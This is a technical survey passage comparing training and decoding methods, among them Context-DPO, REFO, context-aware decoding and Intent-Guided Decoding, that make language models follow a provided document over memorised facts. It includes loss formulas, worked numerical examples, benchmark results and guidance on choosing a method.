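Context-DPO, the method of Bi and colleagues, trains a model to prefer answers faithful to a provided passage over answers from memory. Each training example contains a false passage, a question and two answers with their reasoning. For the question about Bobby Moore's head of state, the preferred answer follows the passage's false facts to "Željko Komšić", while the rejected answer follows the true facts to "Charles III". A program writes both answers from database facts, so nobody has to label them.

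The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] ),

where *x* is the passage and question, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. As in GRPO, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref the original. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

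The two models start out identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. Unlike GRPO, the method needs no new samples during training, so it works even if the model would never have written the faithful answer itself.

On single-fact ConFiQA questions, Context-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's share of faithful replies from 35.8% to 69.7%. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised it only to 36.9%, so the rejected answers seem to matter. Context-DPO changed scores by at most about 2 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without providing documents.

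Gupta and Gupta found that much of this gain depends on the test resembling the training data. After training on ConFiQA pairs, their 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the passage's answer instead of the memorized one in 96.4% of ConFiQA cases, up from 58.6%. On CounterFact, a different set of false statements, the rate rose by an average of only 9.2 points over four runs. Most of the ConFiQA gain appeared in the first 160 of 800 training steps. But on HotpotQA, whose passages are true, F1 fell by 3.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 9.5 for a Llama model of similar size.

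SCOPE also trains on preference pairs, but a pipeline generates them for one task without human labels. Si and colleagues trained it on 10,000 XSum articles. It raised FaithScore on XSum by 6.1 points, while CANOE raised it by 10.2 without training on any summaries. On ConFiQA, SCOPE lowered exact match but raised containment, probably because its replies became longer.

*Retrieval heads* are attention heads that fetch information from the context. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces RHIO, a method that switches off some of these heads so that the model loses track of the document and makes the kind of mistake it might make in practice. Given a lease, for example, the model might make up a deadline for returning the deposit.

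RHIO then trains the model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each with a control token that marks which kind it is. When the model answers a question, the system compares its predictions under the two tokens and amplifies the difference. Huang and colleagues report that RHIO outperformed GPT-4o on GroundBench, a benchmark they compiled from five sets of questions with long answers. CANOE's evaluation doesn't include RHIO, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

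### REFO's repeated self-training

Fixed pairs become less useful as a model improves, because it may already avoid the rejected answers. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, generate new pairs as training proceeds. Each of their five rounds uses 1,000 real search queries with a document for each, and has two steps:

1. The model answers each question with the document and without it. The answer written with the document is the preferred one. HHEM, Vectara's checker, scores both, and training uses only pairs in which the preferred answer scores sufficiently higher.
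2. The updated model answers again with the document. Its new answer is preferred to the one from the previous version, provided that the checker finds a large enough improvement. This step runs up to twice and stops if the model no longer improves.

A variant, Att-REFO, gives more weight to pairs in which the model paid more attention to the document than to its own earlier words. It improved faster in the early rounds, but neither version was consistently better at the end.

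Llama-3-8B trained with REFO found the document's answer in 90.1% of name-swapped questions, compared with 73.5% for the original model and 82.8% for Context-DPO. REFO also raised the model's score from 33.7% to 74.0% on ConFiQA questions with every step false. The model kept its ability to follow complex instructions, whereas SCOPE lowered the score for that ability from 2.75 to 0.16 when Wang and colleagues trained it on the same data. SCOPE was designed for data matched to a single task, which may explain the drop.

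The results for Qwen2.5-7B were weaker. On the same ConFiQA questions, REFO scored 43.2% and Att-REFO 50.4%, while DECORE, which needs no training, scored 58.7%. Wang and colleagues started from a model that already had some fine-tuning for faithfulness, so some of the gain over the original model may come from that fine-tuning. For long answers, they measured only word overlap with a reference answer, which can't show whether a response contains invented details. They did not compare REFO with CANOE.

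### Changing only how the model chooses words

Context-aware decoding (CAD), proposed by Shi and colleagues in 2023, leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each step, the system computes the probability of every possible next token with the document and without it, then combines the two:

p(y) ∝ p(y | c, q) · [ p(y | c, q) / p(y | q) ]^α,

where *c* is the context, *q* the question and the answer so far, and α the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the model answers as usual.

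Suppose a false passage raises the probability of "Lyon" from 1% to 40% and lowers that of "Paris" from 95% to 60%. The model would normally still answer "Paris". With α = 1, "Lyon" scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.01) = 16 and "Paris" scores 0.6 × (0.6/0.95) = 0.38, so the model answers "Lyon" instead.

The same formula can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, because CAD raises the score of any word that the document makes more likely, whether or not that word answers the question. If a true passage leaves the probability of "Paris" at 95%, its score is 0.95. But if the passage also mentions the Seine and raises that word's probability from 0.01% to 1%, "Seine" scores 0.01 × (0.01/0.0001) = 1, which is higher than the score for "Paris".

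Results for CAD are mixed. In *SI-FACT* (2025), CAD raised the share of answers that followed a contrary passage from 57.3% to 69.8%. A carefully worded prompt reached 69.2%, and training the model on contrasting responses reached 76.0%. In the ProbeRAG comparison, CAD made Llama-3.1-8B worse on every test.

Later variants limit the correction, but their results depend on its settings. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) tests several settings of COIECD, which constrains when the context can change the prediction. One setting gained 7.4 points on false passages and lost 2.2 on ordinary ones. A milder setting gained 2.0 points on false passages and 0.4 on ordinary ones, while another lost 21.0 and 4.1.

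Training has a clearer advantage when documents disagree with one another. Ma and colleagues compared plain GRPO with CK-PLUG, a decoding method that adjusts token probabilities when it detects a conflict. With Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 65.0 F1 on ConflictBank and CK-PLUG scored 40.3. On RAMDocs, which neither method had trained on, the scores were closer, at 44.9 and 40.7.

Gupta and Gupta tried another approach that needs no training. They estimated a direction in the model's internal activations that separates answers based on the passage from answers based on memory, and shifted the activations along that direction as the model wrote. At a strength that passed their checks for side effects, this recovered 35% of the gain from DPO.

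### Letting the request decide

All these decoding methods need a policy for when to trust the document. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, base this policy on the user's request. Their system, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), has a strict mode for when the user asks it to follow the document and a truth mode for when the user warns that the document may be wrong.

IGD makes three kinds of prediction. One uses the user's original prompt, one uses a relevant snippet with an instruction to follow it, and one uses no document. The last is an average over three differently worded prompts. If the answers from memory are stable and much more probable than the document's answer, and the original prompt doesn't favour the document's answer, IGD uses the memory answer directly. Otherwise, it adjusts each token:

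p_final(y) ∝ p_user(y) · [ p_context(y) / p_memory(y) ]^λ.

A positive λ shifts the prediction toward the document, a negative λ shifts it toward memory, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the probabilities of "Lyon" and "Paris" are 70% and 30% with the user's prompt, 95% and 5% with the snippet, and 2% and 95% from memory. With λ = 0.5, "Lyon" gets about 99% of the probability shared by the two names. With λ = −0.5, "Paris" gets about 93% of it.

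The system sets λ close to 0 when the document and memory predictions agree. When they differ, it starts with a 90% preference for the document in strict mode and 30% in truth mode, then adjusts for how confident and reliable each source seems.

The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy. The passages in the first three tests contain false claims. The correct answer is the false claim in strict mode and the true answer in truth mode. The passages in SQuAD are true.

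| Test | Strict, ordinary decoding | Strict, IGD | Truth, ordinary decoding | Truth, IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-swapped questions | 50.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 62.0 |
| CounterFact | 99.8 | 100.0 | 30.2 | 67.6 |
| ConflictBank | 85.4 | 88.0 | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| SQuAD | 88.4 | 87.6 | 89.4 | 85.0 |

In strict mode, a clear instruction alone was enough for CounterFact. IGD helped most in truth mode, where the original model often repeated the false claim despite the warning, but IGD also lowered accuracy on SQuAD by 4.4 points. IGD can't recover facts that the model never learned, and a product would have to detect from the request which mode the user wants. Jin and colleagues didn't test IGD on long answers.

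### Choosing a method

A developer who can't change the model's weights should begin with the prompt. In the ProbeRAG comparison, KRE came within 2 points of Context-DPO on single-fact ConFiQA questions, but its FaithEval score fell from 53.1 to 12.1. The developer should therefore test a prompt on the product's documents and answer format. Decoding methods require reading and adjusting the probability of each token, which many hosted services don't allow.

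When compute for training is limited, the choice depends on how many questions the system will answer. IGD needs no training but makes several predictions for every token, so the extra compute it uses grows with each answer. For a busy service, a short DPO run may take less compute overall. REFO reduces the resources needed for training by updating only a small set of added weights, but it still has to generate and score new answers in every round.

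Context-DPO is a sensible first choice if the product needs only short answers and the developer can build preference pairs that resemble the real questions. The evaluation should include true passages, since training can lower accuracy on them. CANOE is more attractive when questions vary or require several steps and the developer has the resources to sample and score many answers.

Among these methods, CANOE has the broadest published evidence for long answers, and it can train on short questions with known answers. A reward that checks individual claims is a better fit if the main danger is an invented clause or dose. A developer with many documents but no answer keys could try REFO and have people check a sample of the long answers for unsupported claims.
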